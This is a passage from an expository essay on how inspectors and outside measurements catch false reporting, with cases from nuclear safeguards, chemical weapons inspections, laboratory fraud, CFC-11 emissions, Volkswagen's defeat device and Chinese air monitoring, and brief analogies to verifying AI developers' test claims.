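The reviewers of the clinker estimate noticed a problem because 0.40 tons of carbon dioxide per ton of clinker was an unusual ratio. A country that wanted to deceive them could report only 8 million tons of clinker and apply the correct factor. Its reported emissions would be about 4.2 million tons, close to the original 4.0 million, and the ratio would look normal.

To catch this, a reviewer needs information that the compilers have not also changed. Cement sales, exports or kiln fuel use might imply 10 million tons of clinker. If the government had altered those statistics too, the reviewer would have to see the plants' own production logs and invoices, and choose which plants to check. A reviewer who receives an AI developer's summary of its test results but not the raw transcripts is in a similar position.

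In the Greek case, comparing the interest figure with the debt office's database would have revealed a €450 million discrepancy. Access to the database might not have been enough, because Eurostat would still have had to know it existed and pick the interest figure from hundreds of other items. Staff who can safely report problems make this search much shorter. Between October 16 and 21, 2009, the head of Greece's statistical service repeatedly contacted Eurostat to complain of political interference, and on October 22 Eurostat published the Greek figures with a reservation.

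## Inspecting sites, records and samples

An inspector who doubts a country's clinker figure can go to a cement plant, read the production logs, and compare them with the kilns and the stock in the yard. How much this helps depends on where the inspector may go, how much warning the plant gets, and what happens if the plant refuses.

### From declaration to finding

Suppose a country stores plutonium for reactor fuel in 200 sealed cans, each holding 0.8 kilograms. An inspection starts with a declaration in which the operator lists each can's number, weight and contents, giving inspectors specific claims to test.

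The inspectorate then decides which sites to visit. For civilian nuclear material, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does this. Its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) explains that IAEA analysts list the routes a country could take to obtain material for a weapon and estimate how long each would take. The IAEA checks short routes, and routes that use sensitive material such as separated plutonium, more often and more intensively. The store with 200 cans would get many visits and a uranium mine very few.

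Next, the inspectorate may announce the visit up to a week ahead or arrive without notice. On site, inspectors compare the declaration with the operator's own records, such as weighing slips and delivery notes. They count the cans and choose some at random. They check the seal on each chosen can, weigh the can and measure its radiation, which shows whether it contains roughly the right amount of plutonium. They also take a little powder from a few cans for a laboratory to analyze.

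Finally, the inspectorate compares all the results with the declaration and asks the operator to explain any difference. If the explanation is not good enough, the inspectorate reports a finding to its governing body.

### How many cans to check

Measuring all 200 cans would be slow and would expose people to radiation, so inspectors need to know how many are enough. If they check n of N cans at random, any particular false can has a chance of 1 − n/N of escaping the sample. If r cans are false, the chance that all of them escape is about (1 − n/N)ʳ. Setting this equal to β, the accepted chance of missing them all, gives the sampling rule:

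n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/r))

For 200 cans, with β at 0.05 and ten false cans:

n ≈ 200 × (1 − 0.05^(1/10)) ≈ 52

If only one of the cans is false, the inspectors have to check 190. Sampling is therefore efficient for catching large-scale cheating but not for finding a single false item.

The rule is approximate because it assumes that the checks miss each false can independently. Krieger and Burr show in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that the exact calculation gives the same number of checks or up to three fewer in all cases relevant to nuclear inspection. For ten false cans in 200, it gives 51 checks.

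The value of r depends on how much plutonium would have to go missing to matter. The IAEA uses a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out the possibility of a bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms, so someone would have to empty ten cans holding 0.8 kilograms each (r = 10). If each can held 2 kilograms, four would be enough (r = 4), and inspectors would have to check 106 cans.

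Real cans vary in weight. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* examines an operator who takes a significant quantity from as few items as possible. This operator would empty the fullest cans, so inspectors who calculate r, the number of cans the operator must empty, from the average weight may choose too small a sample.

An operator could also take a little from every can. The store holds 160 kilograms, so taking 5 percent of each can's contents yields the same 8 kilograms. Measuring any one can would then expose the theft, but only if the instrument can detect a 5 percent shortfall. A quick radiation check might miss it. Inspectors therefore use quick checks on many cans and slower, more accurate measurements on a few.

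The rule works only if the operator cannot predict which cans the inspectors will choose, and it covers only the 200 cans on the list.

### Accounting for nuclear material

Counting cans is not enough in a factory that turns plutonium powder into fuel, because the material moves through pipes, furnaces and waste bins. Inspectors there rely on a balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

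Suppose the factory starts with 300 kilograms of plutonium, receives 700, ships 690 and has 304 left. The balance is 6 kilograms. If its standard uncertainty is 5 kilograms, the expanded uncertainty is 10, so measurement error could easily explain the gap. Measurement error could also hide the theft of enough plutonium for a bomb. The problem is worse at larger plants, where a small percentage error amounts to a lot of plutonium. The IAEA therefore also uses cameras and seals, which can reveal movements of material that the balance doesn't detect.

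The operator could bring the unexplained amount in the balance down to zero by falsely reporting a closing stock of 310 kilograms. A statistics manual by the IAEA (1982) distinguishes measurement errors from "mistakes", where the reported value differs by any amount from the measured one. The calculations assume that the data contain no mistakes, so inspectors test this assumption by remeasuring some items and comparing their results with the operator's.

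### North Korea's plutonium

In its first declaration to the IAEA, in May 1992, North Korea said it had separated plutonium from used reactor fuel only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams. Inspectors visited the plant at Yongbyon, took samples of the plutonium and waste, and wiped surfaces around the equipment with cloths to pick up particles.

Laboratories could date the plutonium because one of its isotopes, plutonium-241, decays into americium with a half-life of about 14 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, so the ratio of americium to plutonium-241 shows how long ago the separation took place. The ratio is about 5 atoms to 100 after one year, 10 to 100 after two, and 16 to 100 after three. If North Korea had separated plutonium only once, all the samples should have given the same date. Instead, they indicated separate batches in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium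 in the waste did not match the declared product either.

The analysis showed that the declared history was false, but not whether grams or kilograms of plutonium were missing. The United States had spotted two undeclared sites in satellite images, and they appeared to hold waste that might have shown the amount. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, calling them military sites, and in March it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it had accepted inspection.

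Inspectors could still have worked out how long the fuel had been in North Korea's reactor by measuring rods from known positions. This would have shown whether operators had replaced an earlier load and extracted its plutonium. But in 1994 the operators unloaded about 8,000 rods without preserving the record of their positions. The IAEA never established how much plutonium was missing, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

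### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

In Iraq in the 1980s, the inspectors' samples and counts agreed with Iraq's declaration, but the declaration left out most of the nuclear program. Inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research center near Baghdad, checked the declared reactor fuel and found no diversion. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly working on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha and partly at undeclared sites.

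After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the United Nations Security Council gave inspectors far wider access. That June, Iraqi soldiers kept inspectors out of a base near Fallujah and fired warning shots as the inspectors photographed trucks leaving with enrichment equipment. Larger samples at Tuwaitha would not have revealed this equipment, because it was not on the list from which inspectors drew the samples.

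The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, and its governing board approved the model text in 1997. A country that accepts the protocol must declare much more, including uranium mines, the manufacture of key equipment, and fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can ask to see any place on a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for another inspection. They can also visit some other locations to resolve questions, and wipe surfaces to collect particles.

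Inspections under the protocol have detected things that ordinary inspections would have missed. The IAEA reported in June 2025 that it had found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared locations in Iran (Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad), after visits that began in 2019. Iran had delayed access to two of them for months. Particles are hard to clean away completely, so inspectors who arrive late can still find evidence, although they may not be able to determine from it where the material went.

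States can decline the protocol. By June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements with the IAEA and 144 had the protocol in force. Thirteen states with little or no declared nuclear material were still using an old form of agreement that suspends the agency's right to inspect. The agency no longer draws any conclusion about these states.

### What nuclear inspection costs

The IAEA's 2026 operating budget allots €171.4 million to nuclear verification, 39 percent of the €436.1 million total. Its budget document lists another €51 million of verification needs without regular funding.

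In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, collected nearly 1,000 samples, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Dividing the 2026 budget by the number of verifications in 2025 gives about €57,000 per verification. Much of this pays for laboratories, cameras and analysts in Vienna rather than for the visit.

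According to the IAEA, the work covered more than 1,300 facilities and other locations in 2024, so each location was verified a little over twice on average. Nuclear Engineering International reported that inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2023. That is about 11 days per location, though the agency concentrates its effort on the most sensitive ones.

The IAEA pays for inspections from its regular budget, but its *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) says that improvements in equipment and methods increasingly depend on voluntary contributions. Late payment is also a risk. In a statement on the agency's 2025 accounts, the EU complained that €124.2 million of regular contributions, nearly a third of what members owed for that year, remained unpaid.

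### Routine checks in the chemical industry

Chemical industry inspectors deal with far more plants, and with materials that have many lawful uses. Manufacturers use thiodiglycol in inks and dyes, for example, but it can also be converted to mustard gas in one step. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires countries to declare plants that handle such substances, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague inspects them.

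The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains weapons such as sarin and their closest ingredients, Schedule 2 contains other ingredients with limited commercial uses, and Schedule 3 contains ingredients that industry makes in bulk. Plants that make other organic chemicals form a fourth group, because some could switch to making weapons. Inspectors visit a country's single small-scale Schedule 1 facility twice a year on average, according to the American Chemical Society. Plants in the lower-risk groups are much less likely to be visited. Before the pandemic, the OPCW planned 241 industry inspections a year for several thousand plants.

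Inspectors at a plant that uses thiodiglycol might find that it bought 50 tons, used 42 in ink and has 8 in its tanks. They check these figures against invoices and production logs, as nuclear inspectors do with a material balance. They also look at the equipment, because corrosion-resistant reactors and unusually powerful ventilation would be suspicious in a plant that claims to make only ink.

A sample from a chemical plant could prove that the plant made something other than what it declared, but could also reveal its commercial recipes. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can therefore run its analytical instrument in a "blinded" mode, which compares the sample only with a library of chemicals relevant to the treaty. Inspectors learn only whether the sample contains any of those chemicals. For analysis away from the site, the OPCW uses laboratories that must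 do well in its proficiency tests to keep their designation.

The blinded instrument is an example of managed access. The treaty permits several other measures, mainly for inspections at sensitive sites:

- Staff can cover equipment, remove confidential papers and log off computers.
- The country can admit only certain inspectors to the most sensitive places.
- Inspectors can choose a number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them.

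A country that withholds full access must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that it is complying. These limits on access make inspection acceptable to companies and armed forces, but they also weaken it. Suppose inspectors may enter 10 of the 40 buildings at a military base, chosen at random. If one building hides a weapons laboratory, they have a 75 percent chance of missing it. If four do, the chance of missing all four is 30 percent. Random selection is much more likely to detect activity spread over a whole site than activity in a single room.

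### The challenge inspection nobody has requested

Routine inspections cover only declared plants, so the treaty also lets any member demand a "challenge" inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The accused country has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty's scope.

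No country has publicly used this power. Arms Control Association (2021) urged members to set a precedent, more than two decades after the treaty took effect, but no request has become public since. The OPCW investigated chemical attacks in Syria through special missions it created for that purpose instead.

The timetable is one reason for the lack of requests. The accused country gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive at its airport, and then has up to 108 hours to let them onto the site. Together these can give it about five days, which is long enough to empty a small laboratory. The country must record the vehicles that leave during this time, and the inspectors can check most of them, but they cannot search people or private cars leaving the site.

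If an inspection found nothing, the accused country could present the result as proof of innocence. The accuser would also have to supply evidence, which might expose a spy or reveal how good its satellites are. And the accused country could respond by demanding entry to one of the accuser's military sites. The United States has repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the treaty, and Cuba has accused the United States over its base at Guantánamo Bay, but neither accuser asked for an inspection.

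*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention (2019)* argues that the United States and its allies should have requested a challenge inspection in April 2018 instead of bombing three Syrian sites after a chemical attack on the town of Douma. It also questions the choice of one of the targets. An inspection could have tested the American claims without the risks of an airstrike. However, OPCW inspectors had already visited one of the bombed sites, the Barzah research center, in 2017 and reported no banned activity, so the United States had little reason to expect that another visit, announced in advance, would support its case.

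The unused power to request an inspection may still deter some cheating, because a government cannot be sure its rivals will never use it. But the threat is weaker after decades in which countries have made accusations without requesting an inspection.

### Fraud in animal tests

Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), near Chicago, tested drugs, pesticides and other chemicals on animals for the companies that sold them. Regulators used the results to decide whether the products were safe. Rosner and Markowitz write in *"Ashamed" to Put His Name to It* that IBT conducted about 22,000 toxicology studies, between 35 and 40 percent of all those done in private American laboratories.

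Until the mid-1970s, regulators mostly read the final reports, which looked normal. In 1976 Adrian Gross, a scientist at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), inspected the laboratory and its raw data. According to OnePointe Solutions, a laboratory furniture supplier, Gross kept finding the abbreviation "TBD/TBA" and eventually learned that it meant "too badly decomposed". Animals had rotted before anyone examined them, although the studies depended on finding out what had killed them. In 1977 the laboratory's staff shredded large numbers of documents.

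OnePointe Solutions also reports that an FDA audit judged 618 of 867 IBT studies, or 71 percent, invalid. This figure comes from a secondary source and may not hold for all 22,000 studies. If it is roughly right, an auditor who picked three studies at random and traced them back to the raw data would have had about a 98 percent chance of finding at least one invalid study. The fraud lasted because regulators were not making such checks.

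In 1981, a federal grand jury indicted four former IBT managers in *United States of America vs. Joseph C. Calandra*. A jury convicted three of them in 1983. The judge declared a mistrial for Calandra, the former president, who was ill.

*USA Population Safety at Risk*, an account by the research-quality body RQA, says that a wider FDA survey found similar problems at other laboratories. The FDA responded with rules called Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), which took effect in June 1979. Every study must have a written plan and a named director responsible for it. Staff must record observations promptly, date and sign them, and explain any later change without erasing the original. The laboratory must keep the raw data and preserved tissues, and a quality unit independent of the study's staff must inspect the work while it is under way.

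These rules make it possible to reconstruct what happened in a test, but they do not make the test scientifically sound. A laboratory can follow them perfectly while using too few animals. Suppose a laboratory reports that ten of 200 rats developed tumors. An auditor can pick a rat, check that its weekly weights stop on the recorded date of death, and ask to see the tissue slide. If staff had invented the records of ten rats, the auditor would need to trace about 52 rats to have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one of the ten, the same number as for the plutonium cans.

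Under the FDA's instructions to inspectors, headquarters names the studies to audit in a directed inspection. In routine surveillance, inspectors can choose studies themselves if headquarters has not named suitable ones. They also examine several studies that the laboratory has labeled as not covered by the rules, to check that the label is right. Otherwise a laboratory could use that label to keep its worst work away from inspectors.

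Violations found in one inspection can cast doubt on a laboratory's other work. FDA's *Warning Letter* to a testing facility inspected from January 15 to 24, 2025, lists studies affected by the violations but states that the list is incomplete.

Inspectors can still miss fraud if they read the wrong records. Able Laboratories, an American maker of generic drugs, passed several FDA inspections before inspectors uncovered large-scale falsification in 2005 (Chromatography Online, 2025). The fraud centered on the software that processed the company's chemical test results. A printout shows only the final result, while the electronic files can show that an analyst reprocessed a failing result until it passed. The FDA inspected drug manufacturing under separate rules from GLP, but the scandal led inspectors in both fields to focus more on electronic records.

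### One inspection for many countries

A company that sold a pesticide in ten countries might once have had to repeat the same animal test for several of them. In 1981 the members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed to accept each other's safety data if the laboratory followed the OECD's test guidelines and Good Laboratory Practice (GLP). Countries outside the OECD can also join this arrangement, called Mutual Acceptance of Data. Concawe, a research body for European oil refiners, counts about 150 of the test guidelines.

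A regulator in Canada can rely on a rat study from a German laboratory because German inspectors check that laboratory. This makes each country depend on the weakest inspectorate in the group, so inspectors from other countries periodically visit each national inspectorate to evaluate how it works.

OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019) estimates that the organization's chemical safety work saves governments and industry more than €309 million a year. APEC's *OECD Mutual Acceptance of Data for Chemicals* breaks this down into savings of €317.9 million minus costs of €8.8 million, and adds that testing of new industrial chemicals needs 32,702 fewer animals a year. The €309 million estimate covers more than mutual acceptance and is based partly on surveys of governments and companies. An earlier estimate, based on data from 2006 to 2008, put net savings at €177 million after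 the OECD subtracted the cost of taking part and of its own staff. If the newer figure was calculated the same way, it leaves out what laboratories spend on keeping GLP records and what countries spend on inspecting them.

Even so, the savings give honest laboratories and their clients a reason to want inspections. A laboratory that fails an inspection may lose customers who need to use its data abroad.

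### How inspected parties escape

The powers of these inspectorates differ most in where they can go and in what a refusal costs.

| Inspection | Where inspectors can go | Typical notice | What can follow a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA, ordinary agreement | Agreed points at declared sites | 24 hours to a week, with some unannounced visits | A report to the UN Security Council |
| IAEA, Additional Protocol | Anywhere on a nuclear site, and some other locations | 24 hours, or two hours during another visit | A report to the UN Security Council |
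| OPCW, routine | Declared plants | 48 hours for Schedule 2, 120 hours for Schedule 3 and other plants | Action by member states |
| OPCW, challenge | Anywhere in a member country | 12 hours before arrival, then up to 108 hours | Action by member states |
| FDA, safety tests | Laboratories whose studies support applications to the FDA | None required | The FDA disregards the studies |

Inspectors who can visit only declared sites will miss hidden ones, as happened in Iraq. Wider rights of entry help only if the inspectors know where to look, and the clue usually has to come from outside the inspection, such as from a defector, a satellite image or a purchase of unusual equipment. A testing laboratory cannot hide a study as easily, because the client has to submit the report to get the product approved, and the report names the laboratory.

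The effect of advance notice depends on what the inspectors are looking for. With 48 hours' warning, a laboratory could fill in missing signatures or coach its staff. It would struggle to produce convincing tissue slides for animals that never existed, and the operators of an enrichment plant could not remove every uranium particle. Inspectors who have to give notice should therefore concentrate on evidence that takes a long time to fake or remove.

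A country may cite secrecy out of genuine concern or as an excuse, and outsiders can find it hard to tell which, as North Korea's reference to military sites shows. Managed access helps when a country has a real secret and wants to prove its innocence. If the country won't offer even another form of proof, inspectors can report the refusal but cannot say why it refused.

War can also stop inspections. After Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the agency lost access to the country's stock of highly enriched uranium. It normally aims to detect a diversion of such uranium within about a month. The agency asked Iran for a special report on its enriched uranium and for updated design information on the damaged sites (IAEA, 2025). In January 2026 it warned Iran that without declarations and access it could not rule out that declared material had gone missing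 (IAEA, 2026). Iran replied that attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections legally untenable. Renewed fighting stopped all fieldwork in February, and by early June inspectors had made only one routine visit, to the Bushehr power plant (IAEA, 2026).

The FDA can get its inspectors into a laboratory without military force or the Security Council, because a laboratory that refuses them loses the use of its studies and its clients cannot get their products approved. North Korea needed no such approval, so it could refuse entry, accept the diplomatic consequences and keep whatever plutonium it had. A regulator could put an AI developer in the laboratory's position by making the release of a model depend on inspection.

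## Measuring again without the reporter's help

A government can turn inspectors away at the gate, but it cannot keep gas from drifting over the border. Some quantities leave a trace outside the reporter's control, and some products are on sale to anyone who wants to test them. In either case a checker can measure again without asking permission. (A backcheck, an unannounced remeasurement of some of an auditor's readings, applies the same idea to the auditor.)

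The trace has to be large enough to measure. Suppose a regulator who distrusts Millbrook's figures samples the river below the factory instead. The river contains 1.0 µg/L of lead upstream and carries 100 times as much water as the factory discharges. If the factory's water contains 10.5 µg/L, just over its limit, the mixed river water contains 1.094 µg/L, compared with 1.089 µg/L at exactly the limit. No routine test could distinguish the two. But if the factory secretly dumps waste containing 500 µg/L, the lead concentration in the river rises to 5.9 µg/L, which any competent laboratory would notice.

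### A rise in CFC-11 that nobody reported

CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers once used mainly to make insulating foam. It destroys ozone in the upper atmosphere, so the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, required rich countries to stop producing it by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. Governments report their production to the treaty's secretariat, and according to those reports, production had ended by the start of 2010. Old foams and cooling equipment would keep leaking the gas, but the leaks should have shrunk each year.

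Two networks measure CFC-11 at remote sites around the world, one run by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and the other, AGAGE, by an international group of research institutes. According to *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021), the concentration fell by about 2.0 parts per trillion (ppt) a year between 2002 and 2012. From 2014 to 2018, when the fall should have been speeding up, it slowed to about 1.1 ppt a year. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres also grew, from 1.8 to 2.9 ppt, which indicated a source in the north. Volcanoes could not be responsible, because air trapped in polar snow from before CFCs were manufactured contains no detectable CFC-11.

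To turn concentrations into emissions, scientists treat the atmosphere like a leaking tank:

emissions = change in the stock + amount destroyed

One ppt of CFC-11 in the whole atmosphere weighs about 25,000 metric tons. Around 2010 the concentration was roughly 240 ppt, or 6 million tons. If the gas lasts 56 years on average, sunlight was destroying about 107,000 tons a year. But the concentration was falling by only 2.0 ppt a year, or 50,000 tons, so emissions must have been about 57,000 tons a year. By 2016 the concentration was about 230 ppt. The same arithmetic gives 103,000 tons destroyed that year, a decline of 27,500 tons and emissions of about 75,000 tons.

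The rough calculation therefore gives a rise of 18,000 tons a year. Nobody knows the lifetime exactly, but an error in it affects the rise much less than the totals. With a lifetime of 52 years, both emissions figures go up by about 8,000 tons and the difference between them hardly changes.

Air movements are a bigger problem. Air from the upper atmosphere, which contains less CFC-11, mixes downward faster in some years than in others, and this can look like a change in emissions. Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues, who announced the rise in emissions in 2018, put it at 13,000 ± 5,000 tons a year but warned that air movements might explain as much as 40 to 60 percent of it. Later modeling made that unlikely. Chipperfield and colleagues report a rise of 13,000 ± 7,000 tons a year after correction for air movements.

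The ± 7,000 is a standard uncertainty. Doubling it gives a range of −1,000 to 27,000, which just includes zero, so this figure alone would not show that emissions rose. Several other observations support a rise. Each network found one by itself, of 11,000 tons in one case and 17,000 in the other before the correction. The difference in concentration between the hemispheres grew, as expected if the new emissions came from the north, and instruments downwind of China recorded stronger plumes.

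### Following the plumes to eastern China

Remote stations can measure the world's total well because they are far from any factory. Finding the source requires stations close enough to detect polluted air before it disperses. Two of these, on Jeju Island in South Korea and Hateruma Island in Japan, recorded short spikes in CFC-11 when the wind came from nearby industrial regions, and the spikes grew from 2013 onward.

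Researchers used weather records to work out where the air in each spike had been. They used a computer model to estimate how much a ton of emissions from each place would have raised the reading at the station, then looked for the pattern of emissions that best reproduced all the readings. One spike could have come from anywhere along the wind's path, but hundreds of spikes on different winds narrowed the possibilities. The increase came mainly from Shandong and Hebei provinces.

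The table gives the estimates, in thousands of metric tons a year, from Chipperfield and colleagues and from NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021).

| Period | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| 2014–2017 | 69 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

CFC emissions from eastern China rose by about 7,000 tons a year. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced ‘mystery emissions’ of CFCs back to eastern China* puts this at 40 to 60 percent of the global rise, at least. Chipperfield and colleagues later estimated the share at 60 ± 40 percent. The range is wide because the regional and global increases are both uncertain, and dividing one by the other compounds the uncertainty.

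Emissions of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, suggested that factories were making new CFC-11 and that old foam was not simply leaking faster. Some carbon tetrachloride escapes during manufacture. Emissions of it from eastern China rose from about 6,000 tons a year in 2011–2012 to nearly 11,000 in 2014–2017, then fell back to about 6,000.

The air measurements could not identify a factory or show whether the Chinese government knew, which required investigation on the ground. In 2018 the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency and *The New York Times* both found evidence that Chinese firms were still producing and using CFC-11, though neither could tell how much. One possible motive is that a legal substitute came under restrictions in 2013 and some foam makers did not want to switch to the next one.

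The Chinese authorities promised a crackdown. In 2019 global CFC-11 emissions were 18,000 ± 6,000 tons lower than in 2018, and eastern China accounted for about 60 percent of the decline from the 2014–2017 level. Publicity probably contributed to the decline but may not fully explain it. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride, and of a second gas that factories usually produce along with CFC-11, began to fall in eastern China in 2016 or 2017, so some production had probably stopped before Montzka and colleagues published their findings.

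The treaty limits production, which the networks do not measure. Only 25 to 45 percent of the CFC-11 used to make foam escapes during production and installation, and the rest stays in the foam for years. Factories therefore probably made two to four times as much CFC-11 as the extra amount emitted. NOAA estimates that between 46,000 and 112,000 tons of CFC-11 were still in products in eastern China in 2019.

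### Emissions without an address

Nobody has located the source of the rest of the global rise. A station can usually locate emissions within about 1,000 kilometers, and in the 2010s no station covered most of Africa, South America or large parts of Asia. China had a suitable station near Beijing, but contamination from local sources interrupted its record in mid-2011. According to Dialogue Earth, if the factories in eastern China had been a few hundred kilometers farther west or south, the stations in Korea and Japan would not have detected their emissions.

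*Gaps in the Global Coverage of Atmospheric Monitoring of Controlled Substances* (Mylona, Newman and colleagues, 2024) contrasts air measurements with emissions inventories. Inventories attribute emissions to particular activities but leave out deliberate violations. Air measurements include sources that nobody reported, though they do not show which activity is responsible. An expert reviewer can therefore use air measurements to find that an inventory is wrong, but may still not know which entry to correct.

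HFC-23 is a powerful greenhouse gas and a byproduct of making a common refrigerant. *Issues for discussion by and information for the attention of the Thirty-Seventh* (Ozone Secretariat, 2025) gives measured global emissions of about 14,200 tons in 2023, but an expert panel could account for only 1,600 to 3,700 tons from known sources. Regional measurements located 43 ± 10 percent of the global total. Factories may be destroying less of the gas than they report, or there may be an unknown source. *Expanding the Watch* (Dulguerov, Kaveri and Moreno Valero, 2026) notes that the gap has persisted for years. In November 2026 the members of the Montreal Protocol asked for more analysis and encouraged countries to share their measurements voluntarily.

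### Cars that were clean on the rollers

With cars, a checker does not have to wait for the wind. Anyone can buy or rent one and drive it.

For decades, regulators in Europe and the United States tested a car's exhaust in a laboratory. The car stood with its driven wheels on rollers while a driver followed a fixed pattern of speeds. Europe's pattern took just under 20 minutes and covered 11 kilometers. Because everyone used the same pattern, the results were comparable, but every manufacturer also knew exactly what the test would involve.

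Volkswagen used this knowledge to cheat. Its engine software monitored the steering wheel, speed, running time and air pressure. A car whose wheels turn for 20 minutes while nobody steers is probably on rollers. When the readings fit that pattern, the software ran the pollution controls at full strength. On the road it cut them back, which saved fuel and reduced wear. The EPA later found that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog.

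The people who exposed this fraud found it by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, knew that diesel cars in Europe polluted more on the road than in the laboratory. It expected cars built for the stricter American limits to do better, and hoped to use them as an example. It gave a team at West Virginia University a grant of about $50,000 to find out whether they did.

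In 2013 the team drove a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5 in California with portable instruments sampling the exhaust. They also drove the Passat from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014) reported nitrogen oxide emissions of 15 to 35 times the limit for the Jetta, depending on the route, and 5 to 20 times the limit for the Passat. The BMW mostly stayed at or below the limit.

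The study tested only three cars, so it could not show how many others had the problem, but its design ruled out several innocent explanations. The BMW's results made it hard to blame the instruments or the roads. The two Volkswagens also passed the standard test on rollers at a California state laboratory, so their pollution controls were not broken. The results pointed to a difference between how the cars behaved in the laboratory and on the road, but did not explain it.

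Finding the reason took another 16 months. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update in December 2014. California's regulator tested the updated cars and found that they still polluted too much on the road. It then refused to approve the 2016 models without an explanation. In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted that it had installed the software. About 11 million cars worldwide had it. The scandal cost the company more than €30 billion.

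Outsiders eventually found the software instructions as well. Contag and colleagues (2017), in *How They Did It*, examined about 900 versions of engine software and found code for recognizing the emissions test in roughly 400. The code was much better evidence of intent than any exhaust reading, but few people would have known to look for it without the road tests.

### Testing on European roads

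The European Union began preparing a road test before the scandal. It became binding for new types of car in September 2017 and for all new cars two years later. The car carries portable instruments for 90 to 120 minutes through town, country and motorway traffic. No two trips are alike, so software cannot detect the test from a fixed pattern of speeds.

The EU's laboratory limit for diesel nitrogen oxides is 80 milligrams per kilometer. The EU at first allowed 2.1 times as much on the road (168 milligrams), and later 1.43 times as much (114 milligrams). Part of the margin covers the uncertainty of the portable instruments, but the 168-milligram limit was also a concession to manufacturers who needed time to redesign their engines.

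A manufacturer could still prepare a car specially for its approval test, as a laboratory can give a proficiency test sample to its best analyst. Two further checks use ordinary cars. In-service testing checks cars that customers have driven for up to five years or 100,000 kilometers. The other check is market surveillance. A law that took effect in September 2020 requires each country to check at least one vehicle for every 40,000 new registrations, though only some of these checks have to cover emissions. The European Commission can also test cars itself and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle. Before that law, a manufacturer chose which national authority approved its cars and paid for the work, and the other countries had to accept the approval.

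The gap between diesel cars' nitrogen oxide emissions on the road and the legal limit has narrowed a great deal. The ICCT reported in 2014 that 15 diesel cars built to the newest European standard emitted on average about seven times the limit on the road. In 2019 ADAC, the German motoring club, found that diesels approved under the road test emitted 76 percent less than earlier cars built to the same laboratory limit. A 76 percent cut would reduce emissions from seven times the limit, or 560 milligrams per kilometer, to about 134, compared with a limit of 80. This estimate is rough because the two groups tested different cars in different ways, but it suggests that most of the gap closed.

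These averages do not cover every kind of driving. The rules set limits on temperature, altitude and acceleration, and a manufacturer has less reason to keep emissions low outside them. A car's software might also detect the portable equipment, which hangs off the back. Roadside devices that shine a beam of light through passing exhaust put nothing on the car for software to detect. They measure each car for less than a second, so researchers need readings from many cars of the same model.

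The new tests did little about cars already sold. The ICCT estimated in 2023 that about 13 million diesels with extreme nitrogen oxide emissions were still on the road in the EU and Britain.

### Taking the instrument out of local hands

Until the 2010s, the official air pollution figures for a Chinese city came from the city's own environmental bureau. Its staff ran the monitors and reported the results to higher levels of government, which judged local leaders partly on air quality. Starting in 2012, the central government switched stations to automatic monitors that sent their readings directly to Beijing.

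Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, tested the old figures by comparing readings from 654 stations shortly before and after each was automated. Real pollution varies with the weather and the season, but automating a monitor does not change it, and cities automated on different dates. A jump that appears repeatedly on the date of automation must therefore come from the measuring or the reporting.

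Reported levels of PM10, particles less than 10 micrometers across, immediately rose by 35 percent and stayed higher. A city that had been reporting 100 micrograms per cubic meter would now report 135, so the old system had left out about a quarter of the pollution. Satellite measurements of haze showed no matching jump. People noticed the new figures and searched online more often for face masks and air filters.

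The design gives convincing evidence of the size of the gap but less convincing evidence of its cause. Local staff may have lowered the numbers, picked the better readings or maintained their equipment badly, and some of the jump could come from differences between the old and new instruments. Other evidence points to manipulation. *Effortless Perfection* (Ghanem and Zhang, 2014) found that about half of the Chinese cities it studied reported suspiciously many days that only just qualified as a "blue-sky day".

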